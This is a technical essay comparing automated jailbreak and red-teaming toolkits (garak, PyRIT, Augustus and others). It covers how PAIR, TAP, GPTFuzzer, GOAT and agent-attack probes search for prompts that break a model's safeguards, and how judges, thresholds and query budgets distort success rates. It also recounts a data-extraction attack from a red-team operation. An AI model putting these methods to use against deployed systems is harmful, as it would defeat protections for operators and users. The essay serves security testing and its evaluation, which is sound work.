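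Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several positive verdicts per objective before stopping. If 22% of positives are genuine, as in their labelled set, a single positive is probably false, but five independent positives would include at least one genuine success 71% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because positives on the same objective are likely to share an error. Someone must also check which of the five, if any, are genuine.

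Gao and Schwinn and colleagues also suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate stays at about 8%, because that judge mainly errs by missing real successes, which the correction ignores. Dividing by recall as well would correct both estimates, but only if precision and recall were measured on similar replies. Precision falls as real successes become rarer. With Llama Guard's error rates from Chao and colleagues' test, 88% of its positives are genuine if half of the replies are real successes, but only 28% are if one in 20 is. A tester who scans a resistant target therefore needs new labels from that scan, because precision measured on an easier target would make the corrected rate too high.

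## How garak packages these methods

garak splits a test into parts that a tester can swap. One part contacts the target, and others supply the prompts, alter them and judge the replies. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer each do all of this in a single loop. The split makes it easy to run the same prompts on any chatbot, but it suits a fixed list better than a loop, because garak normally judges the replies only after it has sent all the prompts.

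### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester writes ten prompts to get the code word "marigold" out of the shop's chatbot. In garak, these prompts form a *probe*, the part that supplies prompts. The tester also chooses a *generator*, which connects garak to the target. According to Derczynski and colleagues, any Python function or programming interface that returns text can be a generator, so a tester can scan either a bare model or a whole application, including its filters. In garak's default mode, a *harness* starts the probe and looks up which *detectors*, or judges, the probe specifies.

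The test then runs as follows, according to the garak documentation on probes and NVIDIA's overview.

1. The probe turns each prompt into an *attempt*, a record with room for the target's replies.
2. If the tester has loaded any *buffs*, these alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
3. The generator sends each prompt to the target. garak adds the replies to the attempt and writes it to a report file.
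4. When the probe has finished, the detectors score the replies.
5. An *evaluator* counts the scores and prints one row of results for each detector.

At five replies per prompt, the ten prompts produce 50 replies. If eight contain the code word, the row shows that 42 of 50 replies passed, so the failure rate is 16%. garak also writes a *hit log*, which holds only the attempts that a detector counted as failures of the target. A reviewer checking the detector's results can start there.

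The 16% is a share of replies, while the success rates in the PAIR and TAP papers are shares of objectives. garak's *Reporting* describes a second figure that comes closer to theirs. It is the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a failure, averaged over all prompts. If a prompt has n replies and c of them are failures,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One failure in five replies gives 20% for k = 1, 40% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 5. If the eight leaks came from eight different prompts, hit@5 for the whole probe is 80%. If two prompts produced all eight, it is 20%, although the share of bad replies is 16% both times.

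garak also adds a 95% confidence interval to a success rate once there are at least 30 results. The interval assumes a perfect detector unless garak has measurements of that detector's errors.

### Why a buff can hold only half of GPTFuzzer

Derczynski and colleagues compared buffs to fuzzing and wrote in 2024 that GPTFuzzer could be wrapped as a buff. NVIDIA's current overview doesn't show that anyone has done this. Its examples of buffs are encoding, paraphrasing and translation.

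GPTFuzzer also fits awkwardly into garak's order of steps. Buffs run before the first prompt is sent, and detectors run after the last reply arrives. A buff could therefore apply GPTFuzzer's rewriting operators to a list of templates, but it would have no verdicts for deciding which rewrites to keep unless it queried the target and a judge itself. GPTFuzzer's results came largely from using past successes to choose the next seed, which a buff without verdicts couldn't do. The full method would fit better inside a probe, where garak puts TAP.

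### The tap module

garak's tap module wraps a community version of TAP from the company Robust Intelligence. It contains three probes.

| Probe | Runs by default? | Source of prompts | Models needed besides the target | Streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | no | live search | attacker model and evaluator | 1 |
| PAIR | no | live search | attacker model and evaluator | 2 |
| TAPCached | yes | stored file | none | – |

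According to the garak documentation, both live probes use a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10, the same values as in Mehrotra and colleagues' main experiments. The default attacker and evaluator models differ from the paper's. The attacker is Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model from Mistral that runs on the tester's own computer, and the evaluator is gpt-5-nano, a commercial model from OpenAI. The documentation warns that the evaluator has to be particularly capable, as Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 in that role had shown. gpt-5-nano is a much newer model and may be good enough, but a tester would need to check its verdicts before trusting a search that found nothing.

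Both live probes also come with a single default objective. garak's *Writing a Probe* advises contributors to give a probe at least about thirty prompts, because a sample of one gives poor statistics. A live TAP search may send far more than thirty prompts, but by default they all pursue the same objective, so the TAP paper would count the whole search as one success or failure. A tester who wants a success rate comparable with the paper's has to supply a list of objectives.

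Garak improves on the papers by using a separate detector, rather than the evaluator, to produce the reported score, which amounts to held-out scoring. How much this helps depends on the detector. Its name, MitigationBypass, suggests that it checks only whether the model refused, not whether the reply achieved the objective. If so, it could count an off-topic answer as a success.

The documentation describes garak's PAIR probe as TAP run with PAIR's settings, which would make it equivalent to PAIR, but the defaults listed under that description are TAP's.

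| Setting | PAIR in Chao and colleagues' 2024 experiments | PAIR in garak's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts per round in each stream | 1 | 4 |
| Pruning | none | on |
| Rounds | 3 | 10 |
| Streams | 30 | 2 |

With these values the probe would run TAP with two streams instead of one. garak's documentation lists the same numbers for the stable release and the latest version. The error may be only in the documentation, since the code could replace the values when the probe starts. Until the developers clear this up, a "PAIR" result from garak cannot safely be compared with a published one. Microsoft's PyRIT also builds PAIR on top of TAP, but its *PAIROrchestrator* has no width or branching setting, and its default depth is three, as in the paper.

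### atkgen, an attacker trained on conversations

PAIR and TAP give a general-purpose model written instructions for attacking. The atkgen probe, which was already part of garak in 2024, uses a model trained for the task. Derczynski and colleagues took a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They ran a toxicity detector over the chatbot's replies, kept the conversations it flagged, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue them as the human had. During a scan, this model reads the target's latest reply and writes the next message. It has no written objective and receives no score.

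The tests covered seven targets, with five exchanges per conversation. A reply counted as toxic if a small classifier scored it above 0.5.

| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The number of conversations per target is ten in the paper's text but twenty in its table caption. Twenty seems more likely, because ten conversations would produce only 50 replies, and a single toxic reply would then make 2%. At about a hundred replies per target, GPT-3.5 produced one toxic reply and GPT-4 about three, too few to rank them. The gap between those two and OPT, an early open-weight model from Meta, is large enough to take seriously.

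Derczynski and colleagues note that developers have used the conversations in the attacker's training data to teach their own models what not to say, so many targets have already been trained against this kind of attack. garak can save its successful attempts and retrain the attacker on them, but its documentation still lists a GPT-2 attacker as the default. Panfilov and colleagues' finding about attackers weaker than their targets probably applies here, so a success rate near zero against a current model may only reflect the weakness of GPT-2.

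The probe's training data and its verdicts also depend on the same detector. If that detector wrongly flags a harmless style of response, the attacker will have learned to provoke that style, and the final count will include those responses.

### What a default scan measures

Unless the tester names particular probes, garak runs all those marked as active. NVIDIA also sells garak's tests as part of a service, NeMo Auditor, whose default settings illustrate such a scan. According to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the default list contains stored prompts from TAP and from AutoDAN, another automatic jailbreak method, and stored suffixes from GCG. It also has well-known jailbreak templates, requests in unusual encodings and tests for leaked training data. The list omits live TAP and live PAIR but includes atkgen, which appears to be the only test on it that uses an attacker model.

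The scan makes about 79,070 requests to the target. They cover many kinds of weakness, and none of them is part of a live search for a jailbreak. Going by the averages in the TAP paper, a tiny share of these requests would be enough for a live search on several objectives.

A default scan therefore mainly tests whether the target resists prompts that are already public. It also includes a weak attacker that tries to provoke toxic language. Failing the scan is a serious finding because anyone can download the same prompts, but passing is much weaker evidence about the target's security, as with any fixed list. 0DIN's *Probes* partly addresses this with packs of more recently disclosed jailbreaks that testers can add to garak, though the packs do not make the test adaptive.

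### Newer probes for conversations and agents

garak's newer adaptive probes cover two kinds of target behaviour that PAIR and TAP leave out. AppSec Santa's page on garak (2026), part of a directory of security tools, reports that version 0.15.0 added a probe for longer conversations and another for agents, which are applications that let a model use tools. Rubin Lake's *Garak Assess* dates that version to May 2026. The current version is 0.18.0.

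The conversation probe implements GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester). Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues argue in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2025) that most automated methods do not reflect how ordinary users exploit a conversation over several turns. In each turn, the attacker model comments on the target's last reply, reasons about it, chooses a strategy and writes the next message. Only the message goes to the target. Unlike in PAIR, the target also sees the earlier turns, so GOAT can find weaknesses that build up gradually.

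According to the garak documentation, GOAT picks five objectives at random from JailbreakBench and allows five turns for each. An inner judge decides when to stop, and a separate detector scores the last turn. The documentation recommends different models for the attacker, the target and the detector's judge, because using one model in several roles may hide real successes.

Requesting several replies per prompt multiplies the messages such a probe sends. If the target gives five different replies to each message, garak sends five follow-ups in the second turn and 25 in the third. The garak class behind these probes therefore stops at a limit. Garak's packaging can also lose results under one of GOAT's optional settings. With that setting on, the search continues until every branch has succeeded or the turns run out, and the detector scores only the final turn, so the report may omit a branch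 that succeeded in the second turn.

The agent probe, agent_breaker, works through an application's tools one by one. It reads a description of them, or asks the agent what tools it has if there is no description. An attacker model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and attacks it up to five times by default. Each attempt opens a new conversation, but the attacker model is given the results of the earlier ones, so this is close to one PAIR stream per tool. The garak documentation describes the check for success as a conversation with the agent. This check can be wrong because an agent may describe an action it never took, or take one without mentioning it, so the tool's own logs would be better evidence.

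Both probes are inactive by default, so updating garak does not add them to a routine scan.

### Red Hat runs the live search last

Red Hat, a software company, builds a different scan from garak's parts. Its *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes the scan as a preview feature that the company does not yet recommend for production use. A language model first writes test prompts in categories such as fraud or hate speech, and customers can add their own categories. The program sends each prompt unaltered, then tries a changed system prompt, a translation and finally a live TAP search. Each step receives only the prompts that failed in the earlier steps.

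The order saves queries, because the query-intensive search runs only where methods that need fewer queries have failed. But it makes the result for TAP hard to interpret. Suppose the target complies with 10 of 100 unaltered prompts, and with another 40 after the changed system prompt and the translation. TAP then runs on the 50 hardest prompts and succeeds on 20. The overall success rate is 70%, and TAP's own rate is 40%. TAP's rate would probably have been higher on all 100 prompts, so the 40% is not comparable with the rates in the TAP paper.

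Sending the unaltered prompt first is good practice, because it shows which failures need no attack. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026) describes a feature based on the same idea, which separates an attack's technique from the behaviour it tries to produce and records whether the target shows that behaviour without any attack. The page describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. Red Hat's settings name a TAP probe of this newer kind, TAPIntent, which garak's own page on the tap module does not list, so it may not have the defaults given there.

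The judge in Red Hat's scan sorts replies into four classes, and only "complied" makes a prompt count as unsafe. If the target returns a web error, the program records a refusal without calling the judge. That makes sense when a filter blocks the prompt with an error message, but errors from an overloaded server would also be recorded as refusals and make the target look safer.

### Are the scores a benchmark?

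Derczynski and colleagues write that it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. Their first reason is that testers choose their own probes and settings, so the results should differ from one run to another. The second is that the same failure can be serious in one application and irrelevant in another. They want a scan to show where a model tends to fail, so that people can decide what to allow before deploying it.

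garak nevertheless compares models itself. According to garak's *Calibration*, its developers run the probes on a set of recent models and compare the target's pass rate with theirs:

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation.

If the other models pass 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a target that passes 60% has a Z-score of +1. garak's guide rates Z-scores above +1 as much better than average, although this target still failed on 40% of its replies. The documentation warns that a model can have a good Z-score but a poor absolute score.

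garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* goes further and reduces a whole scan to one number from 1 to 5. Each result gets a grade for its pass rate and another for its Z-score, and the lower one counts. The program takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the two most important groups of probes, tiers 1 and 2, then gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2. Suppose the tier 1 grades are 5, 5, 5 and 1, and every tier 2 grade is 4. The harmonic mean for tier 1 is 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5, where an ordinary average would be 4. The final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3.0. One bad result therefore pulls the score down sharply, as the designers intended.

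The score leaves out tier 3 and below. Because agent_breaker is in tier 3, an agent could fail every agent_breaker test without changing the score.

The same page describes relying on the score instead of the full report as a security risk, "without exceptions". Scores are comparable only between runs that use the same version of garak and the same settings, and they are expected to get worse as new versions come out. At least four versions have come out since May 2026, so a score from the spring can't serve as a baseline for one from the autumn.

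Organisations still use the results for comparison. Red Hat makes the attack success rate the main figure in its report, and its software lets customers compare runs across models, settings and dates. Rubin Lake, a consultancy, recommends garak as a baseline before release, alongside application-specific tests, but does not consider garak's scores enough to decide whether to ship.

Derczynski and colleagues overstate the practical objection. A developer who keeps garak's version, settings and stored prompts the same can compare two runs to learn whether an update made a chatbot worse. With live probes, the developer would also have to repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

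Their objection about context is stronger. garak's developers choose the tiers and weights, but they cannot know what matters to a particular business. The shop's chatbot could score well and still reveal the code word "marigold", because no default probe tests for it.

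## How PyRIT and similar toolkits package them

Whereas a garak scan runs from a catalogue of tests, a PyRIT test starts with a chosen objective, such as getting the code word "marigold" out of the shop's chatbot. Microsoft built PyRIT for security professionals who plan such tests themselves, so it supplies the parts of a loop separately and lets the tester combine them. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer among the methods it supports. Microsoft has since rewritten the code for all three, and a default PAIR run now differs from one in an older version.

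### One objective and six parts

Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe six kinds of component: datasets, orchestrators, converters, targets, memory and scorers. In the marigold test, the components would work together as follows.

1. A dataset supplies the objective. Datasets can also hold finished prompts and jailbreak templates.
2. An orchestrator runs the test. It passes the objective to an attacker model, which writes the first prompt.
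3. A converter may change the prompt, for example by translating it or turning it into speech. A tester can chain several converters.
4. The target receives the prompt and replies.
5. Memory stores the prompt and the reply in a database.
6. A scorer, PyRIT's name for a judge, checks the reply for "marigold". The orchestrator then stops or asks the attacker model for another prompt.

PyRIT calls anything that can receive a prompt a "target", including the attacker model and a language-model judge. It calls the chatbot under test the "objective target". Because all these models connect in the same way, one can easily replace another. Microsoft wants every part to be swappable. The tester could run the marigold test on a second chatbot by changing only the objective target, or replace the string search with a language-model judge without changing anything else.

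To continue a conversation, the program has to look up the earlier messages in its memory and send them again with the new one. The stored replies also let users check a judge later without querying the target again.

### From orchestrators to attacks

In PyRIT's early versions, each method had its own orchestrator. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, version 0.10.0 rewrote large parts of the package to give attacks a better structure. An attack class now contains the method for pursuing one objective, and a separate executor runs it on a list of objectives, one at a time by default.

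The rewrite also separated objectives from prompts, which earlier versions had stored in the same way. The distinction matters for counting because a loop may send dozens of prompts for each objective. According to *pyrit executor attack*, Microsoft's reference page for these classes, a "completed" objective in the executor's results is one whose run finished, whether or not the attack succeeded. If the target's server fails during some runs, the tester can keep the partial results but has to decide whether to count the unfinished objectives in the total.

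Version 1.0.0 followed on 24 July 2026. Rubin Lake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that this release renamed core concepts again, removed the old interfaces and changed how memory stores conversations, so older scripts and results need converting. Microsoft's reference pages for the TAP and PAIR classes date from before the release, and the defaults they list may not match the installed version.

### TAP and PAIR

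PyRIT's TAP class follows the published steps but uses a smaller tree. The table compares the defaults of this class and PyRIT's two PAIR classes with the settings in the papers.

| Setting | TAP, paper | TAP, PyRIT | PAIR, 2024 paper | PAIR, older PyRIT class | PAIR, newer PyRIT class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from each leaf | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width, or number of streams | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
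| Rounds | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Check for off-topic prompts | on | on | off | off | off |

With these defaults, a TAP search in PyRIT sends at most a few dozen queries per objective, while the paper's settings allow several hundred. The TAP orchestrator that PyRIT used before the rewrite had the same defaults.

Microsoft describes the newer PAIR class, PAIRAttack, as a "thin subclass" of TAP. It reuses TAP's code but fixes the branching factor at one and turns off the topic check. With three streams and a width of three, pruning to the three best leaves removes nothing, so the streams run independently, as they should in PAIR. This is closer to the published method than the PAIR settings in garak's documentation, which branch and prune.

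The search is still much smaller than in the original method. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator* shows that the older class allowed only one stream and, with its default of three rounds, stopped after three queries, where the 2024 paper allowed 90. The newer class allows 15 queries but divides them among fewer, longer streams, although Chao and colleagues had found that many short ones work better. The older class also had its own attacker-model instructions for PAIR, while the newer one uses TAP's. Two PyRIT reports that list "PAIR" may therefore describe quite different tests, and a default run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the published method would also fail.

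PyRIT also accepts weaker replies as successes. Mehrotra and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it scored 10 out of 10. PyRIT rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and compares them with a threshold, which was 0.8 by default in the older classes. A TAP run in Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a guide with examples from June 2026, used 0.7 without the tester setting it. On a 1-to-10 scale, a score of 8 becomes (8 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 0.78, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.8.

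That TAP run shows how a lower threshold can let a false success through. The guide's example used a width and depth of one, so the program sent a single prompt. It reported a success at 0.85, although according to the judge's explanation the reply did not directly address the task. Under the paper's rule, the attack would not have counted as a success. A tester who reads only the outcome would wrongly record that the target had failed.

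Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*, the reference page for an earlier version of the class, says that TAP will not start unless the tester supplies a scorer. The June guide supplies none, so PyRIT had evidently added a default by then. The default makes TAP easier to run, but it also lets a tester get a verdict without having looked at the judge. The results do include the number of branches explored and pruned, and the tester can print the pruned conversations.

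The guide classes TAP as a multi-turn attack, defined as one that sends the target several turns and exploits the conversation history. Taken literally, this means the target sees the earlier turns on a branch, whereas in PAIR as published, every prompt opens a new conversation. A prompt from a PyRIT search may therefore depend on earlier turns, so a developer should check that it works alone before storing it for a cached test.

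### GPTFuzzer as a prompt generator

PyRIT classifies GPTFuzzer as a prompt generator rather than an attack. Microsoft's *Prompt Generators* explains that these generators produce prompts for use in other attacks rather than conversing with the system under test. The classification is a little awkward because the fuzzer also has to query a target. The same page marks GPTFuzzer as optional and says that it can be slow and is included for reference. PAIR is easy to overlook because the guide to multi-turn attacks omits it from its table and mentions it only as a special case of TAP.

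PyRIT's fuzzer follows the research closely. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.promptgen.FuzzerGenerator*, it uses MCTS-Explore to choose seeds. Its defaults match the values in Yu and colleagues' 2024 experiments: 0.1 for the penalty on long lineages, 0.2 for the minimum reward and 0.1 for the chance of stopping early on a path. PyRIT also has a converter for each of the five rewriting operators. The tester supplies the questions and seed templates and can set a query limit.

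By default, the run also stops at the first jailbreak unless the tester sets a higher goal, which removes much of the benefit of that search. The selection formula then has no successes to use, as in Yu and colleagues' single-question tests. A default run can show that a target has a weakness, but not which templates work on many questions.

PyRIT's ready-made option also replaces Yu and colleagues' fast classifier with a language-model judge, which uses a scale written for TAP and counts anything above 0.8 as a success. This judge is slower, which probably contributes to the slowness that Microsoft mentions. Because the judges differ, results from PyRIT's fuzzer are not comparable with the published rates, even with the same seeds and target.

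### A catalogue or a box of parts

garak's ready-made probes make a broad first check easy, but the tester has to write a new probe for anything the catalogue lacks.

PyRIT makes it easy to test a custom objective. The marigold test needs a string search and a sentence describing the objective, and the tester can then run it with a single prompt, PAIR or TAP. The tester still has to choose the objectives, the attacker model and the size of the search, and check that the judge suits the task. Some attacks can run without a scorer, but PyRIT then reports the outcome as "undetermined". A commercial attacker model with content filters may refuse to write the test prompts.

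PyRIT's SequentialAttack class runs several attacks in turn on one objective and by default stops at the first success, so the later attacks' success rates are as hard to interpret as TAP's in Red Hat's scan. PyRIT also offers an "exhaustive" policy, which evidently runs every attack even after one succeeds and would suit a tester who wants to compare methods.

vsriramdas (2026), in *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on a Microsoft blog, sums up PyRIT as "the building blocks, not the pipeline". By the post's count, the blocks included more than 50 datasets and more than 70 converters in April 2026. The description is less accurate than it used to be. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* calls a built-in scanner the primary way to run security assessments. The scanner runs scenarios, which are packages of attacks, datasets and scoring, and so resemble groups of garak probes. The influence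 runs in both directions, since garak has added adaptive probes for conversations and agents, and Rubin Lake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 included techniques taken from garak.

Microsoft also offers a managed version, the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. According to Microsoft (2025), the agent uses PyRIT's attack strategies for automated testing. Rubin Lake adds that the service reports an attack success rate, and that Microsoft, in its documentation, warns of false positives and tells users to review the results.

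People disagree about whether such results should block a software release. The post by vsriramdas explains how to build a scanner around PyRIT that blocks releases automatically. Rubin Lake advises against this while verdicts vary from run to run, and recommends nightly or pre-release runs that a security engineer reviews. Even a judge that rarely errs could block many safe releases. If a release needs a clean result on 100 objectives, and the judge wrongly records a success on one objective in 500, about 18% of safe releases would fail (1 − 0.998^100, assuming independent errors). An automatic block could still work for objectives such as "marigold", where a string search gives a reliable verdict.

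PyRIT stores results in a database that may contain harmful prompts, harmful replies and any private data the target leaked, so Rubin Lake recommends an isolated environment with access controls.

### The Gandalf game

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera. The player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and the defences get stronger with each level. With GPT-4o as the attacker model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

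Gandalf avoids most of the problems with judges because the game confirms when a password is correct. But four passwords are only four objectives, all from the easier end of the game, and many people get through the early levels by hand. The result shows that an attacker model, a target and a judge can work together in PyRIT without a person writing each prompt, but not how often PyRIT succeeds on open-ended requests or whether it does better than a human tester.

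### What Microsoft's testers automated

Microsoft's experience with its own products is broader but less precise evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's AI red team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses before others do. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the growing number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical. They credit PyRIT with helping the team find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more kinds of risk.

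This is a team's judgement of its own tool, not a controlled comparison. The number of products doesn't show how many weaknesses PyRIT found, or how many of those the testers would have missed without it. Still, the team used the tool on real products for years, which is better evidence of its usefulness than a demonstration on a game.

People still decided what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working back to possible attacks. The same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The model's abilities also matter. A small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded requests would probably waste effort. A tester who knows this can skip those tests, which a scanner with a fixed catalogue would still run.

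People also found weaknesses in the connections between parts of an application. In one operation, the team discovered which internal functions an application could use, got it to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote the prompts by hand. A PAIR search, which looks for a single prompt that produces a forbidden reply, would be unlikely to find this because the failure didn't lie in any single reply. An attacker model might have helped with individual steps, but somebody first had to see how they fit together.

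Testing for new kinds of harm is also hard to automate. When the team studied whether a model could persuade people to fall for scams, existing benchmarks helped little because they measure harms that people have already defined. A judge has the same limitation, since someone must first describe what counts as a success. Microsoft had similarly written when it released PyRIT in 2024 that automation is necessary for scale but does not replace manual testing. It used automation for routine tasks and to find areas that needed a closer look.

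PyRIT now supports manual work through CoPyRIT, which Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool* describes as a graphical interface where people can talk to the system under test and record what they find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, an outside assessment from June 2026, rates the toolkit well for multi-turn conversations, scoring and logging, but finds it weaker at tracking an agent's state and analysing long tasks. These weaknesses matter as more applications let models act through tools.

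### Augustus, Dreadnode and PandaGuard

The security company Praetorian makes Augustus, a scanner that closely resembles garak, with more than 210 probes and the same division into generators, buffs and detectors. According to *Augustus* (2026), PAIR and TAP share one engine that refines prompts, prunes candidates and scores replies with a judge. Published PAIR doesn't prune, so a tester would need to check that this step is off before comparing results. For attacks over several turns, Augustus turns on a second judge by default to catch successes the first one missed, but this also gives a failed attack another chance to be scored as a success. Its troubleshooting advice includes lowering the success threshold when scores are high but no attack succeeds. Doing so after seeing the results changes what counts as success, so the new rate can't be compared with the old one.

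Dreadnode's library is closer to PyRIT. Each method is a function that takes an objective, a target, an attacker model and a judge, and Dreadnode now lists functions for PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer. Its TAP function has a width of 10 and a branching factor of 3, and stops at a score of 0.9. The tester sets the total number of attempts. Dreadnode suggests using a cheaper model as the judge, but Mehrotra and colleagues' TAP searches almost always failed when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The library also has a function called GOAT, which stands for Graph of Attacks. In garak and Augustus, GOAT is a different method, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, so someone comparing reports from two tools could confuse them.

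PandaGuard, another toolkit, includes a version of GPTFuzzer that works on one question at a time. Its *panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer package* lists separate limits for queries, jailbreaks, rejected attempts and rounds. All four default to −1, which usually means no limit in such settings, so a tester who keeps the defaults may have no query budget. By contrast, PyRIT's fuzzer stops by default as soon as it finds one jailbreak.

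## How many queries a scan needs

In a 2024 test against Claude-1, PAIR had a budget of 90 queries for each of 100 objectives. It achieved three of them, averaging 13.7 queries on those three and roughly 88 over all 100. Papers and tool documentation may report the budget, the average over successes or the average over all objectives, often without saying which. A tester who plans with the wrong figure can underestimate the number of queries a scan needs by a factor of six.

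### Three different figures

Take the shop's chatbot again, with 50 code words and a budget of 20 queries for each. The test extracts 30 of the words, using six queries on average, and spends all 20 queries on each of the other 20 words. The *ceiling* is 20 queries per objective, the *mean over successes* is 6, and the *mean over all objectives* is (30 × 6 + 20 × 20) / 50 = 11.6. In general,

M = s × Q_s + (1 − s) × Q_f,

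where M is the mean over all objectives, s is the success rate, Q_s is the mean over successes and Q_f is the mean over failures. A tester who wants to know how large a scan will be needs M, or the ceiling if the limit is strict.

Chao and colleagues report Q_s for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues report M for TAP, because it is the number of queries a tester would send on a fresh set of requests. They say they averaged PAIR's queries the same way, but some of their figures are inconsistent with that. Their tests limited PAIR to 60 queries, and it failed on 19% of requests with Gemini Pro. Those failures alone should add 11.4 queries to the average, but the published average is 11.3. If that figure covers only successes, PAIR averaged about 21 queries over all requests, and TAP used fewer on Gemini Pro too, with an average of 12.4.

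The problem is larger in the second set of results, for targets behind a filter. PAIR's average for Llama-2 there is 15.7 queries at a 4% success rate, but including the failures should have raised it to at least 57.6. At least six of PAIR's averages in that set are too low in the same way. TAP appears to use more queries than PAIR on most of the filtered targets, but TAP's mean probably covers all requests, while PAIR's covers only the successful ones.

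### How large a search can get

With the 2024 settings, PAIR sends at most 30 × 3 = 90 queries per objective. Each query also needs one call to the attacker model and one to the judge, so a failed objective takes 270 model calls.

TAP's ceiling takes more work because the tree grows before its width limit takes effect. With a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and ten rounds, the first round sends at most 4 prompts and the second at most 16. Each of the other eight rounds starts from ten leaves and sends at most 40. The total is

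4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser limit of 400 queries, the product of the three settings. Their more exact formula has eleven terms instead of ten, which would make the limit 380.

A search reaches 340 queries to the target only if every prompt is on topic. If half of the rewrites from each leaf are off topic, the attacker model writes 300 prompts over ten rounds, the evaluator checks all 300, and the target and the judge each handle 150. The search then makes 900 model calls, and a sixth of them are queries to the target.

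Searches can use far fewer queries than the ceiling. On Llama-2, TAP failed on 48 of 50 requests but averaged only 66.4 queries, so its failed searches can't have averaged more than about 69. Either most of the attacker model's prompts must have failed the topic check, or whole searches must have run out of prompts early. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 queries even though it succeeded on 60% of requests, so the failed searches probably used well over 200 queries each.

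The garak documentation lists the paper's values for its live TAP probe, so the ceiling is again 340 queries per objective. The probe also allows the attacker model five attempts, presumably to produce a usable prompt, so it could call the attacker up to 1,700 times. The documented defaults for garak's PAIR probe imply a ceiling of 360 queries if its two streams share one width limit and 680 if each has its own. Both figures are at least four times the ceiling in the PAIR paper.

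PyRIT's default TAP search is much smaller. Microsoft describes it as starting with three branches, then splitting each into two in every later round and keeping the best three. Over five rounds, that gives 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 queries. If the code also splits the branches in the first round, the maximum is 30. A tester can check the actual number using the branch counts in PyRIT's results.

### Resistant targets take the most queries

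PAIR's published averages can be converted into means over all objectives by assuming that every failure used all 90 queries. The first two columns of figures below are from Chao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Target | Success | Queries per success, as published | Queries per objective, estimated | All queries divided by successes, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
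| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58.2 | 121 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 60.9 | 119 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 87.7 | 2,900 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 88.6 | 2,200 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – | 90.0 | – |

For Vicuna, the average is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 90 = 19.6 queries per objective. Counting failed attempts, PAIR sent about 2,900 queries for each success on Claude-1, compared with 22 on Vicuna. The queries-per-success figure leaves out failed attempts, which makes Claude-1, at 13.7, look almost as easy as Vicuna and easier than GPT-4. That 13.7 is an average of only three successes, presumably on the three easiest objectives.

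The estimates may be somewhat high, because failed searches don't always use the whole budget. In the *JailbreakBench* paper's run, which had the same query limit, PAIR failed on every objective with Llama-2 and averaged 88 queries, close to the assumed 90. But on GPT-4 it failed on 66% of objectives and averaged only 51 queries. If every failed search had used all 90 queries, the failures alone would have contributed 59 to that average, so some must have stopped early, perhaps at a reply that was first judged a success but not counted as one in the final results.

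Averaging queries over successes alone can also hide the effect of a change to the method. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on Vicuna without the worked examples in the attacker model's instructions. Queries per success rose only from 13.0 to 14.0, but the success rate fell from 93% to 76%. With failed objectives included, the average would have risen from about 18 queries to 32.

Queries per success can also be higher in a run that uses fewer queries overall. The same attacker model and target scored 88% with 10.0 queries per success in the main experiment and 93% with 13.0 in this one. The second run averaged slightly fewer queries over all objectives (18.4 against 19.6). Its queries per success were higher apparently because it achieved a few more of the hard objectives, which take longer.

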